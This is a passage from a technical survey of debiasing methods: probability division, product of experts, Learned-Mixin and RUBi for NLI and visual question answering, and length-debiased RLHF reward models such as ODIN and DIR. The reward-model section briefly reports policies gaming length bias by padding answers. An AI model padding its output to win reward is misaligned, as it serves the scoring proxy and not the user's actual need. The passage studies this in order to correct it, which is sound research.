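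A second experiment used handwritten digits. Each collection had its own digit colour and background colour, which most of its images shared, and the aim was to change only the digit colour. The table gives the percentage of converted images in which the intended attribute changed and the percentage in which the other attribute stayed the same. MLDG, TRM and Fish are *domain generalization* algorithms, which learn to predict the label in a way that works across several datasets.

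| Source of the principal classifier | Digit colour changed | Background kept | Gender changed | Hair colour kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain CycleGAN) | 90.2 | 14.3 | 88.4 | 16.8 |
| MLDG | 94.9 | 91.1 | 90.9 | 53.0 |
| TRM | 89.2 | 96.2 | 92.2 | 56.5 |
| Fish | 93.9 | 98.0 | 88.8 | 42.9 |
| Oracle dataset | 94.9 | 100 | 93.7 | 57.4 |
| Oracle dataset, importance weighting | 90.0 | 100 | 89.1 | 40.6 |

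The best results use an *oracle dataset* in which only $Z_1$ differs between the classes. For faces, this dataset contains men and women, with hair colour balanced within each group. Having such data for the bias cue in an ordinary classification task requires knowing what the cue is and being able to collect or select examples accordingly.

Xu and colleagues also constructed the datasets for the domain generalization experiments, which appear to have less demanding data requirements. For digits, they kept the digit colour equally reliable in two datasets and varied how reliable the background was. For faces, one dataset contained only the two original groups, and the other contained all four combinations of gender and hair colour. They describe the groups as equal in size, so hair colour in the second dataset is unrelated to gender. A classifier trained on that dataset alone would probably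 already be a good principal classifier. TRM's score of 56.5%, close to the oracle's 57.4%, is therefore weak evidence that the method works without an unbiased reference.

Even with the oracle, 43% of the converted faces had the wrong hair colour. A lack of overlap may partly explain this, since collection A has no blond people and collection B has only blond people. Xu and colleagues also used all 202,599 portraits in CelebA, with men as one collection and women as the other. About 2% of the men are blond. With the oracle, the generator kept the hair colour in 95.2% of conversions and changed the gender in 84.0%, compared with 87.0% and 75.3% for plain CycleGAN. This task was much easier to begin with, so comparing the two experiments doesn't isolate the effect of overlap.

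In some tasks, the principal classifier takes very little computation. *Domain adaptation* trains a model on labelled source data and unlabelled target data, often by making the features from the two datasets indistinguishable to a discriminator. This is harmful if the classes have different frequencies in the two datasets, because the features should then differ too. Xu and colleagues divide out what can be predicted about the dataset from the class alone, so that training aligns features only within each class. Their principal classifier is a table of class frequencies, computed using the model's predictions in place of the missing target labels.

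To test this, they kept 70% of the source examples from half of the classes and 30% from the rest, and reversed the percentages in the target data. Division improved an existing method, VADA, by 0.3 to 9.0 percentage points on all seven pairs of datasets. It also beat a version of VADA with importance weights on five of the seven.

### Fairness as a choice of thresholds

The principal classifier is also easy to compute when the dataset records a protected attribute such as gender, because it is the share of each label in each group. If orthogonal variables exist, the quotient satisfies equalized odds exactly, because it depends only on $Z_2$, which is independent of the attribute within each class.

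Xu and colleagues tested the quotient on two standard datasets, Adult, where the task is to predict high incomes and the attribute is gender, and German credit, where the attribute is age. They compared it with three other methods. LAFTR, from *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018), trains features against an adversary that tries to recover the attribute. L-MIFR limits the mutual information between the features and the attribute. The third method is a version of ReBias that penalises the HSIC between the features and the recorded attribute. The *equalized-odds gap* is the difference between the groups' false-positive rates plus the difference between their false-negative rates. The *parity gap* is the difference between their rates of positive predictions.

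| Method | Adult: accuracy | Equalized-odds gap | Parity gap | German: accuracy | Equalized-odds gap | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.5 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 76.0 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| LAFTR, weight 0.5 | 84.0 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 72.7 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| L-MIFR, weight 0.05 | 81.6 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 75.6 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| ReBias, weight 100 | 84.3 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 73.0 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
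| Division | 81.6 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 75.4 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

On Adult, division reduced the equalized-odds gap from 0.20 to 0.12 but lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. LAFTR was more accurate than division, with a smaller equalized-odds gap and the same parity gap. On German credit, division was more accurate than LAFTR, with similar or smaller gaps, but L-MIFR matched or slightly beat division on all three measures. Division's advantage is that it needs no retraining, while the other methods must train a new model for each penalty weight.

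The remaining gap of 0.12 shows that the assumptions do not hold exactly on the Adult dataset. Gender probably correlates with features such as occupation and working hours even among people with similar incomes, and dividing by each group's overall rate cannot remove those correlations.

For a yes-or-no decision, the division only gives each group its own threshold on the full classifier's score. With the income rates in Zhao and Gordon's census data, a man would need 3.5 times the odds a woman needs from the full classifier to receive a positive prediction after division. The base rates determine this ratio, which doesn't necessarily equalise the error rates.

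Choosing the thresholds directly is more sensible, because a search over all pairs of thresholds includes the pair that division produces. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 11,000 models on tabular data to compare such thresholds with more elaborate methods. They took the most accurate underlying model and chose group-specific thresholds for each permitted level of unfairness. This approach matched or beat every other method they tested. Xu and colleagues did not include this baseline, so their experiments don't show that division is a good choice when the attribute is recorded.

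### A full classifier that never learned the signal

Division can only recover a signal that the full classifier uses. The MNIST-CIFAR network that ignored the photographs would give about the same probabilities as a principal classifier for digits, so their quotient would be 50% for every picture, plus noise from calibration errors. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and cite simplicity bias as the likely cause.

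They suggest training the full classifier with methods that encourage networks to use more features, including penalties for having similar input gradients. They also prove that such penalties do not guarantee orthogonality as they define it. If one of these methods gets a network to learn the signal, division is useful for removing the cue that remains, but by then the hardest part of debiasing is already done.

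Training against the principal classifier avoids some of this difficulty, because the main model gains little from repeating what the principal classifier already explains. In *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) take this approach without cue labels. They correct the network's *logits* (the scores it converts into probabilities) inside the training loss, and show that minimising the corrected loss maximises accuracy balanced across groups. They report an average gain of 5.5 percentage points over the best earlier methods.

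*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) combines a similar correction with another way to obtain a biased model. It starts from the image features of CLIP, a network that matches pictures to text, and removes the directions that correspond to the class names. A linear classifier trained on what remains has to rely more on cues. The class names are the unbiased reference, and they take no effort to collect.

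Dividing probabilities is the same as subtracting their logarithms, and recent work still uses division in this form. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) runs a network on the background of a picture and subtracts the resulting logits from the logits for the whole picture. A gate sets the strength of the subtraction according to how misleading the background seems. The corrected logits serve as targets for adversarial training. The method assumes that evidence from the foreground and background approximately adds up in the logits, which is true of ideal classifiers when the foreground and background are independent within each class.

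Two other methods correct a trained network without dividing by a separate classifier. Rügamer and colleagues took features from a network that classifies the sex of people in photographs, and fitted a new final layer whose predictions had no covariance with age or race. This lowered the network's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks examples, only from 0.831 to 0.826. Unlike division, this correction doesn't assume that signal and cue are independent within each class. *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (2026) adjusts a language model's answer logits when the model classifies clinical texts. It tracks how the preferred answer changes from layer to layer, and uses this to decide whether to correct the answer for each document and in which direction.

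## Training a language model beside a frozen biased one

*Product of experts*, the training-based version of division, multiplies the main model's probabilities by those of a frozen biased model to make a joint prediction. Only the main model is trained, and afterward it makes predictions without the biased model. Much of the research on this method concerns language, where a biased model is easy to build by hiding part of the input.

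### Answering from half the input

*Natural language inference* is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). "A man is doing tricks on a skateboard" contradicts "Nobody is doing tricks", and nobody should be able to tell this from the second sentence alone. But *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues, 2019) reports that a classifier that saw only the hypothesis was right about 69% of the time on SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs. Always choosing the most common label gives 34%. Single words in the hypothesis can predict the label. Of the hypotheses containing "sleeping", 88% were contradictions, and so were all of those containing "Nobody".

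Having a language model write the sentences doesn't solve the problem. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on pairs written by GPT-4.

Word overlap is another bias cue, because a hypothesis that repeats the premise's words is usually entailed. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) gives a counterexample in which "The judge and the president advised the scientist" does not entail "The scientist advised the judge", although the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. The HANS test set has 30,000 pairs with complete overlap, half of them entailed and half not. A model that relies only on overlap labels every pair as entailed, so it scores 50%.

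### Multiplying by a frozen model

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a biased model on the cue alone. Let $b_i$ be its probability for label $i$ and $p_i$ the main model's probability. The joint prediction is

$$\hat p_i=\frac{p_i\,b_i}{\sum_j p_j\,b_j}.$$

Training adjusts the main model so that $\hat p$ fits the labels. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the loss is lowest when $\hat p_i$ equals the true probability $P(Y=i\mid X)$. The ideal main model is therefore proportional to $P(Y=i\mid X)/b_i$, the true probability divided by the biased model's.

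As before, this quotient depends only on the signal if the signal and the cue are independent within each class and the biased model is accurate. Clark and colleagues omit the correction for class frequencies, which makes no difference on a balanced dataset such as MultiNLI.

The gradient shows how training reaches this result. Suppose there are only two labels, entailment and contradiction, and let $m$ and $w$ be the main and biased models' log-odds for the correct label. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-(m+w)})$. Its gradient with respect to $m$ has size $1-\sigma(m+w)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and this size equals the probability that the joint prediction gives to the wrong label.

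Suppose the biased model gives "contradiction" a probability of 95% whenever the hypothesis contains a negative word, and the main model starts undecided. The skateboard pair is bias-aligned, so the joint prediction already gives the correct label a probability of 95%, and the gradient is only 0.05. A bias-conflicting pair from MultiNLI has a premise about Jon standing in silence and the hypothesis "Jon didn't say anything", which is entailed. The joint prediction gives entailment a probability of 5%, so the gradient is 0.95. In ordinary training, an undecided model would get a gradient of 0.5 from each pair.

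If 95 of 100 pairs with a negative word are contradictions, then in ordinary training these push the model towards "contradiction" with a total force of 47.5 and the other five push back with 2.5, so the model learns the cue. With product of experts, the opposing forces are 95 × 0.05 = 4.75 and 5 × 0.95 = 4.75. They cancel, so the negative word doesn't push the main model towards either label.

Clark and colleagues point out that the main model learns little from examples the biased model already gets right, so it has less useful training data. They would prefer a method that forced the main model to solve those examples in another way. If the cue is always right, the gradient disappears altogether.

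### Letting the main model decide when to use the biased one

The assumption of independence within each class fails if the main model can detect when the cue is unreliable. Clark and colleagues created such a case by adding tokens to MultiNLI hypotheses. In 80% of the training pairs, the hypothesis began with a token that matched the label 90% of the time and ended in "0". In the other 20%, the starting token was random and the hypothesis ended in "1". The biased model received only the starting token, so it was equally confident in both cases. On pairs ending in "1", the main model learned to cancel this unjustified confidence. It gave the label indicated by the random token an average probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would have given it 33%.

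Their solution, *Learned-Mixin*, adjusts the biased model's influence for each example:

$$\hat p_i\;\propto\;p_i\,b_i^{\,g(x)}.$$

The main model computes a non-negative value $g(x)$ from its last hidden layer. A value of 1 gives product of experts, and 0 ignores the biased model. In the token experiment, $g$ was almost exactly 0 when the starting token was random and averaged 1.91 otherwise. Unbiased accuracy was 75.8%, compared with 71.9% for product of experts, 63.2% for ordinary training and 78.9% for a model trained with random tokens throughout.

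But Learned-Mixin lets the main model learn the cue directly and set $g$ to 0. This happened on Adversarial SQuAD, a reading test that adds a misleading sentence to each passage. The biased model gave the most weight to the sentence that shared the most distinctive words with the question. The average $g$ was 0.13, and the F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, was 42.3, about the same as the 42.5 for ordinary training. Clark and colleagues then added a penalty that is large when the biased model's contribution is close to uniform. The average $g$ rose to 5.16 and the F1 score to 51.8, above the 47.2 for product of experts, but the score on the original passages fell from 80.6 to 75.9.

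The penalty's weight ranged from 0.005 to 2 across tasks and was chosen using the test sets, so the results are not a fair measure of performance on an unknown test distribution.

### A mask for questions about pictures

The question about the colour of bananas comes from *visual question answering*, where a model answers questions about pictures. In *RUBi*, Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019) report that a model that sees only the question is right about 44% of the time on VQA v2, a standard dataset. RUBi adds a question-only branch to the main model and removes it after training. The branch learns at the same time as the main model, unlike the frozen biased model in product of experts.

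The branch produces a number between 0 and 1 for each possible answer, and RUBi multiplies the main model's raw scores by these numbers. In the paper's worked example, the branch favours "yellow" for bananas. If the picture shows a yellow banana, the probability of "yellow" rises from 0.80 to 0.94, and the loss falls from 0.22 to 0.06. If the banana is green, the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20. RUBi therefore shifts learning towards bias-conflicting examples, as product of experts does. However, RUBi multiplies raw scores rather than probabilities, so the division result doesn't apply. Multiplying a negative score by a number near 0 even raises it.

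Cadene and colleagues tested RUBi on VQA-CP v2, in which the common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets. RUBi raised accuracy from 38.5% to 47.1%. On VQA v2, where the common answers don't differ between the sets, it lowered accuracy from 63.1% to 61.2%. The improvement on VQA-CP v2 came from yes-or-no questions (42.9% to 68.7%) and questions about numbers (12.8% to 20.3%). Accuracy on all other questions stayed at 43.2%. A model could also improve on VQA-CP v2 by avoiding the usual training answer. For example, most of the training answers to "is this person skiing" are "yes" and most of the test answers are "no".

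On the same dataset, Clark and colleagues used a biased model whose only input was the question type. Product of experts scored 39.9%, barely above the 39.2% for ordinary training, while Learned-Mixin scored 48.7% without the penalty and 52.1% with it.

### A small network as the biased model

Building any of these biased models requires knowing the cue. *Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) instead assumes that a small network mostly learns cues. Its main model was the 110-million-parameter version of BERT, a 2018 language model, and its biased model was TinyBERT, which has about 4 million parameters. Both learned from the same MultiNLI pairs, on which TinyBERT reached 67% accuracy and BERT 84%.

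In 43% of the 1,000 confidently misclassified training pairs examined, TinyBERT had predicted "contradiction" and the hypothesis contained a negative word. In another 43%, it had predicted "entailment" and the sentences shared many words. TinyBERT had therefore learned both known cues without anyone specifying them.

The next table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of BERT trained on MultiNLI. Clark and colleagues measured the results with word-overlap features, and Sanh and colleagues report the rest. These include a concurrent method whose biased model was a full-sized BERT trained on only 2,000 pairs. Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by one minus the biased model's probability for the correct label.

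| Training | Biased model | MultiNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | HANS, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 84.5 | 98.1 | 26.7 | 62.4 |
| Reweighting | Word overlap | 83.5 | – | – | 69.2 |
| Product of experts | Word overlap | 83.0 | 64.7 | 71.2 | 67.9 |
| Learned-Mixin | Word overlap | 84.3 | – | – | 64.0 |
| Learned-Mixin with penalty | Word overlap | 84.0 | – | – | 66.2 |
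| Product of experts | TinyBERT | 81.4 | 81.1 | 56.4 | 68.8 |
| Product of experts plus ordinary loss | TinyBERT | 83.3 | 94.5 | 41.4 | 67.9 |
| Product of experts | BERT, 2,000 pairs | 80.7 | 86.1 | 55.2 | 70.7 |

With TinyBERT as the biased model, product of experts gained 30 points on the HANS pairs that are not entailed but lost 17 on those that are, so the overall score rose by only 6 points. Part of the gain therefore comes from answering "entailment" less often. Accuracy on MultiNLI fell by 3 points. Adding the ordinary loss with a weight of 0.3 recovered most of those 3 points, but accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs fell to 41.4%. Simple reweighting did better on HANS than any of the methods Clark and colleagues proposed. These differences are hard to interpret because HANS scores vary a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points on the non-entailed pairs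 for product of experts with TinyBERT.

Using a small network as the biased model avoids having to name a cue, but someone still has to choose the network's size. When Sanh and colleagues used a biased model with 41 million parameters, the main model scored 97% on the non-entailed half of HANS, but only 3% on the entailed half and 28% on MultiNLI, where guessing among the three labels would score about 33%. The 97% alone is therefore not evidence that the method worked. A biased model of that size also learns much of the signal, which leaves the main model to learn mainly from the examples the biased model gets wrong.

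They also tested whether the method works as the cue becomes more reliable, by adding a prefix that revealed the label in a chosen share of 20,000 training pairs. Once the prefix was right at least 60% of the time, ordinary training lost accuracy faster than product of experts. As the share approached 100%, product of experts failed too, because almost no bias-conflicting examples remained.

### Calibrating the biased model

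Product of experts needs accurate probabilities for the same reason division does. In the example of 100 pairs with a negative word, suppose the biased model gives "contradiction" 99% instead of 95%. The 95 contradictions then push with a total force of 0.95 and the other five with 4.95, so the main model learns to treat negative words as evidence against contradiction. If the biased model gives only 80%, the totals are 19 and 4, and the main model still learns part of the cue.

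Xiong and colleagues found that, on MultiNLI, the word-overlap model was overconfident and the hypothesis-only model was underconfident. Correcting the word-overlap model's probabilities raised the product-of-experts score from 68.1% to 70.7% on HANS and from 82.8% to 84.1% on MultiNLI, almost matching the 84.2% from ordinary training. Most of the MultiNLI gain came from rescaling confidence, which alone gave 83.9%. Correcting the hypothesis-only model lowered MultiNLI accuracy from 83.2% to 82.7%, as their theory predicts for an underconfident model.

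The improvement on HANS is smaller than the uncorrected method's standard deviation of 3.4 points across runs, but scores also improved in most other versions of the experiment. The exception is Learned-Mixin, whose HANS score fell from 65.5% to 62.7% after calibration. Its $g$ already rescales the biased model's probabilities, so the theory doesn't apply to it.

### Unbiased answers from biased features

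Product of experts acts on the main model's output, and its loss has no term for the model's features. Belinkov and colleagues tried to remove the cue from the features instead. Their network encoded the premise and hypothesis as separate vectors. They trained an adversary to predict the label from the hypothesis vector, and used gradient reversal to train the encoder to make this prediction harder.

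The method lowered accuracy on SNLI only slightly, from 84.2% to 83.6%, and the adversary's predictions became poor. But when Belinkov and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its hypothesis vectors, that classifier did almost as well as an ordinary hypothesis-only model. Training had hidden the information from one adversary without removing it. Even with vectors from an untrained, random encoder, a classifier reached 63.3% accuracy, probably because the pre-trained word vectors fed into the encoder already contained the cue.

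A second version replaced some premises with random ones and penalised the network for still predicting the original label. It removed more of the information but reduced SNLI accuracy to 78.3%. On a subset of SNLI chosen to be hard for hypothesis-only models, accuracy fell from 68.0% to 55.6%, though a model that had stopped using the cue should have an advantage there.

Models trained beside a biased one also keep the cue in their features. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, froze BERT models after training and fitted a *probe*, a linear classifier trained to detect the cue from the features. They measured how easily the cue could be detected by *compression*, the factor by which the features shorten a description of the probe's labels. A compression of 1 means the features don't shorten the description.

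One probe tested for the cue that the hypothesis appears as a subsequence of the premise. Compression was 1.9 for BERT before it learned the task, 3.2 after ordinary training on MultiNLI, 3.9 after product of experts with a frozen TinyBERT, and 4.3 when TinyBERT kept learning too. It was highest, at 4.7, for a related method that gives less weight to examples the biased model gets right. That method also had the best accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs with this cue, 57.6% compared with 6.5% for ordinary training. Making this method stronger also made the cue easier to extract.

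Mendelson and Belinkov tested seven combinations of cue and dataset. In six of them, the models that improved most on tests designed to defeat the cue also tended to have features from which the cue was easier to extract, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.76. In the seventh, the correlation was −0.26. Each correlation covers only six to eight models. Two methods trained on SNLI were also exceptions, improving on HANS without making word overlap easier to extract. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) confirmed the general pattern for several existing methods, but its own method, which acts on the features, made the cues harder to extract.

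Although the debiased models encode the cue, they may not answer from it. In the earlier linear example, subtracting part of the swamp score from the frog score made the output independent of the swamp score, but the calculation still needed that score. A language model may similarly have to detect word overlap to avoid being misled by it. Mendelson and Belinkov suggest that the extra information might even help a model generalise. But reusing the features is risky, because a new final layer trained on skewed data can learn to rely on the cue again.

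### Newer language models

Product of experts seems to help less when the main model is already better. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested it on BERT and on RoBERTa, a 2019 model with more extensive pre-training. The paper also automated the search for cues. A language model proposed patterns as short programs, such as a test for negative words, and statistical tests kept those that predicted a label. Another model then edited each pattern out of sentences, while trying to preserve the correct label, to check whether the classifier's answer changed. This confirmed nine of ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The biased model took the confirmed patterns as input.

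Product of experts raised BERT's HANS score from 52.4% to 63.8% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.0%. The gain for BERT is less impressive because ordinary training alone reached about 62% in the older studies. The ranking of methods also depended on the task. On CivilComments, product of experts raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 66.0%, but retraining only the final layer on groups balanced for the same patterns reached 71.8%.

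Larger models can still rely on word overlap. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 baseline that scored 98.9% on the entailed half of HANS and 42.3% on the other half. BERT shows the same imbalance more severely. HANS also tests only one kind of cue at a time. In *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025), three language models did much worse on a test combining three simple cues than on HANS, and even worse with five. Larger models generally did better. Existing debiasing methods improved on plain prompting but still did poorly with five cues, which is a problem for any method whose biased model captures only one.

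Recent work on these models has also tried correcting the data. *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) presents a method that automatically identifies and removes dataset biases. It beat ordinary fine-tuning on HANS and on PAWS, another challenge set, without losing accuracy on data like the training set. A competing method that relied on prior knowledge of the biases did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on PAWS. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, filters out pairs with obvious cues before training. A rule that predicts the label from word overlap alone had an F1 score of 57.0% before filtering and 39.7% on the hardest filtered version. None of these results shows whether training beside a frozen biased model would help a language model of this size.

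## Separating length from quality in reward models

Some classifiers are used to train other models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A *reward model*, usually a language model, learns to predict their choices by scoring each answer. Another language model, the *policy*, learns to write answers that score well. If the reward model relies on a bias cue, the policy learns to produce that cue.

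The best-documented cue is length. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *ODIN* that raters preferred the longer answer in 66% of their test pairs. Policies exploit this by padding their answers. When asked to prove that 3 + 5 = 9, one policy corrected the sum, repeated the correction as a basic maths fact and offered further help. This took 69 tokens (words or pieces of words), while a policy trained with ODIN made the same correction in 18.

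Length is easy to measure by counting tokens, so the main methods for separating it from quality use length itself as their unbiased reference. They don't need preference data in which length and quality are unrelated.

### Two heads, one of them discarded

A reward model scores an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as $r(x,y)$. It predicts that people will prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function.

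ODIN computes two scores from the same features $h$: a quality score $r_Q=W_Qh$ and a length score $r_L=W_Lh$. The sum of the two has to predict the raters' choices. Adding scores inside the sigmoid is equivalent to multiplying two models' probabilities, so this part is a product of experts. A second loss term separates the scores:

$$|\rho(r_Q,L)|-\rho(r_L,L).$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens and $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation over a batch. The term reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it.

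A third term, $|W_QW_L^\top|$, pushes the two weight vectors towards orthogonality. It can't replace the second term, because orthogonal weights can still give correlated outputs, as in the frog-and-swamp example. Setting $W_Q$ to zero would satisfy both penalties but make the quality score useless, so Chen and colleagues normalise the weights. After training, they discard the length head and train the policy on the quality score alone.

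ODIN was trained on 22,065 examples from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. The table compares it with an ordinary reward model. Kendall's coefficient is the share of answer pairs in which the higher-scoring answer is longer, minus the share in which it is shorter. The other columns give accuracy in per cent.

| Reward model | Kendall's coefficient | All pairs | Preferred answer longer | Preferred answer shorter |
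|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.422 | 70.1 | 86.8 | 39.3 |
| ODIN without orthogonality term | −0.04 | 70.1 | 83.3 | 44.8 |
| ODIN | 0.008 | 69.2 | 82.4 | 45.4 |

ODIN's Pearson correlation with length was −0.03. The correlation penalty did most of the work, and the orthogonality term changed little.

### What zero correlation leaves in place

The last two columns show that ODIN still favours long answers. When the preferred answer was the shorter one, ODIN chose the longer one 54.6% of the time. Combined with the 66% figure, this means it chose the longer answer in about 73% of all pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model and 66% for the raters.

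This is possible because the correlation pools answers to different prompts. Suppose a reward model scores answers of 100 and 200 words to one prompt at 1.5 and 2.5, and answers of 300 and 400 words to another prompt at 1 and 2. The correlation between score and length is zero, but the longer answer scores higher for both prompts. Raising or lowering all the scores for one prompt doesn't affect any comparison the raters made, so a model can reduce the penalty this way without changing any preference.

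Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found the same problem in a published method that adjusts scores after training. On the AlpacaEval prompts, the method cut the average size of the pooled correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But within individual prompts, all four of the newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the adjustment, and for three of them this preference was stronger than their original length preference, whether that had been for longer or shorter answers.

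Zero correlation also permits non-linear dependence, as in the earlier example of $V = U^2$. If scores peak at 300 words, a policy will learn to write 300 words whatever the question. Chen and colleagues point out that ODIN also brought the rank correlations close to zero, although it was trained to reduce only the Pearson correlation. This rules out a steadily rising curve, but rank correlations can also miss a peak.

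### When longer answers are better

Some of the dependence on length is legitimate. A complete set of instructions needs more words than one with a missing step, and a rater who prefers it may not care about length. A reward model that chose the longer answer exactly half the time would have to disagree with the OpenAssistant raters on at least 16% of pairs. Whether those disagreements would be mistakes depends on why the raters preferred the longer answers, which token counts don't show.

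ODIN's loss partly allows for this by computing the correlation between length and score separately for preferred and rejected answers, a linear version of conditional independence. Preferred answers can therefore be both longer and higher-scoring on average. But among preferred answers, an excellent one may also be longer than an adequate one, and the penalty works against scoring the excellent one higher.

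The distinction between length and quality is easier to test in mathematics, because an answer can grow longer without becoming more or less correct. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) therefore allow scores to vary with length, as long as extra words don't change whether a reward model prefers the right answer or the wrong one. There is no comparable way to hold quality fixed for open-ended questions.

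### Policies trained with ODIN

Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare each policy's answers to 300 prompts with those of Vicuna-7B, the starting model for training. GPT-4 also tends to favour long answers, so they compared each method's best score at a given average length. ODIN's policies scored higher than the alternatives at every average length from 210 tokens up. The alternatives, which included explicit length penalties and limits on the reward, were tuned with more compute.

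Eight college students also compared answers from policies matched for average length, using 60 prompts in each comparison. They preferred ODIN's policies in every comparison, by a larger margin when the answers were longer. On standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, ODIN's policies scored within about 0.2 points of Vicuna, except on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, where they scored two points higher.

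### A small, noisy model as the length expert

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, had already applied product of experts to reward models. Their main model has 7 billion parameters and their biased model has 560 million. They add random noise to the biased model's input, which obscures the meaning of the words but not their number. They train both models together and use only the main one to score the policy's answers. The method never measures length, so it relies on the assumption that a small model given noisy text will learn little besides length.

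That assumption is doubtful. In a test of different model sizes, the biased model's accuracy rose from 56.4% at 560 million parameters to 66.7% at 7.1 billion, and was always within one percentage point of the main model's. Estimating length shouldn't require billions of parameters, so the larger biased models had probably learned part of the signal.

Product of experts reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.39 to 0.30 for a reward model based on BLOOMZ, from 0.28 to 0.22 for one based on LLaMA, and from 0.18 to 0.15 for one based on Alpaca. On one dataset, reinforcement learning made Alpaca's answers 34% longer with an ordinary reward model and 14% longer with product of experts.

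Human judges gave the new policy a win rate of 57.5% against the ordinary RLHF policy, counting ties as half a win, but only 54.2% against the model before any reinforcement learning. Ordinary RLHF may therefore have made the answers slightly worse. Shen and colleagues say that their method reduces length bias but may not eliminate it, and that they had the resources for only a small human evaluation.

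### Matching scores across lengths

A penalty can also compare the whole distribution of scores at different lengths. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) sort answers into bins by length and penalise the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) between the scores in every pair of bins. MMD is a kernel measure related to HSIC, and with a suitable kernel it is zero only when two distributions are identical. With narrow enough bins, it would therefore detect a score that peaks at a middle length. Like Veitch and colleagues, Wang and colleagues test an unconditional penalty and a conditional one, which here treats preferred and rejected answers separately.

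The paper gives its length results only as graphs. In plots of GPT-style win rates against length, both versions did better than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. A stronger MMD penalty moved shorter answers up the reward model's ranking.

These win rates measure how often a policy beat the same language model before reinforcement learning. Without exact figures, the size of the improvement is hard to compare with ODIN's.

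### Making the longer answer hard to identify

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, propose DIR, which also targets non-linear dependence. It reduces the mutual information between the reward model's features and a yes-or-no cue $b$, which records whether the preferred answer is longer than the rejected one. A small classifier $q$ tries to predict $b$ from $H$, the difference between the two answers' features, and the reward model learns to lower

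$$\mathbb{E}_{p(H,b)}[\log q(b\mid H)]-\mathbb{E}_{p(H)p(b)}[\log q(b\mid H)].$$

The first average measures how well $q$ predicts the true value of $b$, and the second measures how well it does when the values are shuffled among pairs. If $q$ is accurate, the difference is an upper bound on the mutual information. As with adversarial training, a weak classifier may miss information that remains.

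DIR compares answers to the same prompt, so shifting all of a prompt's scores equally doesn't lower the penalty. DIR also always subtracts the rejected answer's features from the preferred answer's. Full independence would therefore make the reward model equally accurate whether the preferred answer is longer or shorter. A perfect model can achieve this even if most preferred answers are longer. However, $b$ doesn't include how much longer an answer is.

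On RM-Bench, a test for reward models, DIR lowered the correlation between score and length only from 0.533 to 0.468. The ordinary model had the 0.533 correlation even though the preferred answers in its training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones, so length bias evidently doesn't require a simple preference for length in the data.

Li and colleagues also trained policies from Llama 3.1 8B with several reward models. ALBM penalises the Pearson correlation with length, as ODIN does, while InfoRM compresses the reward model's features without targeting any particular cue. The table gives average accuracy on nine benchmarks, the same average without TriviaQA, and the length-corrected win rate against a version of GPT-4, all in per cent.

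| Reward model | Nine benchmarks | Without TriviaQA | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 62.8 | 66.6 | – |
| Ordinary (Skywork) | 63.3 | 65.1 | 13.2 |
| Ordinary with length penalty | 61.4 | 63.1 | – |
| Product of experts | 63.1 | 65.0 | 11.4 |
| ALBM | 63.9 | 65.4 | 10.6 |
| InfoRM | 62.8 | 66.8 | 11.0 |
| DIR | 66.2 | 67.5 | 19.7 |

DIR scores highest in every column, but most of its gain over the starting model comes from TriviaQA. Without that test, product of experts and ALBM score below the starting model. DIR's answers on another test averaged 679 tokens, compared with 754 for the baseline.

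Raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 10 increased accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where style and quality conflict, from 47.9% to 64.4%, but lowered accuracy on the easy pairs from 88.9% to 74.9%. Accuracy on a second reward-model test also dropped sharply.

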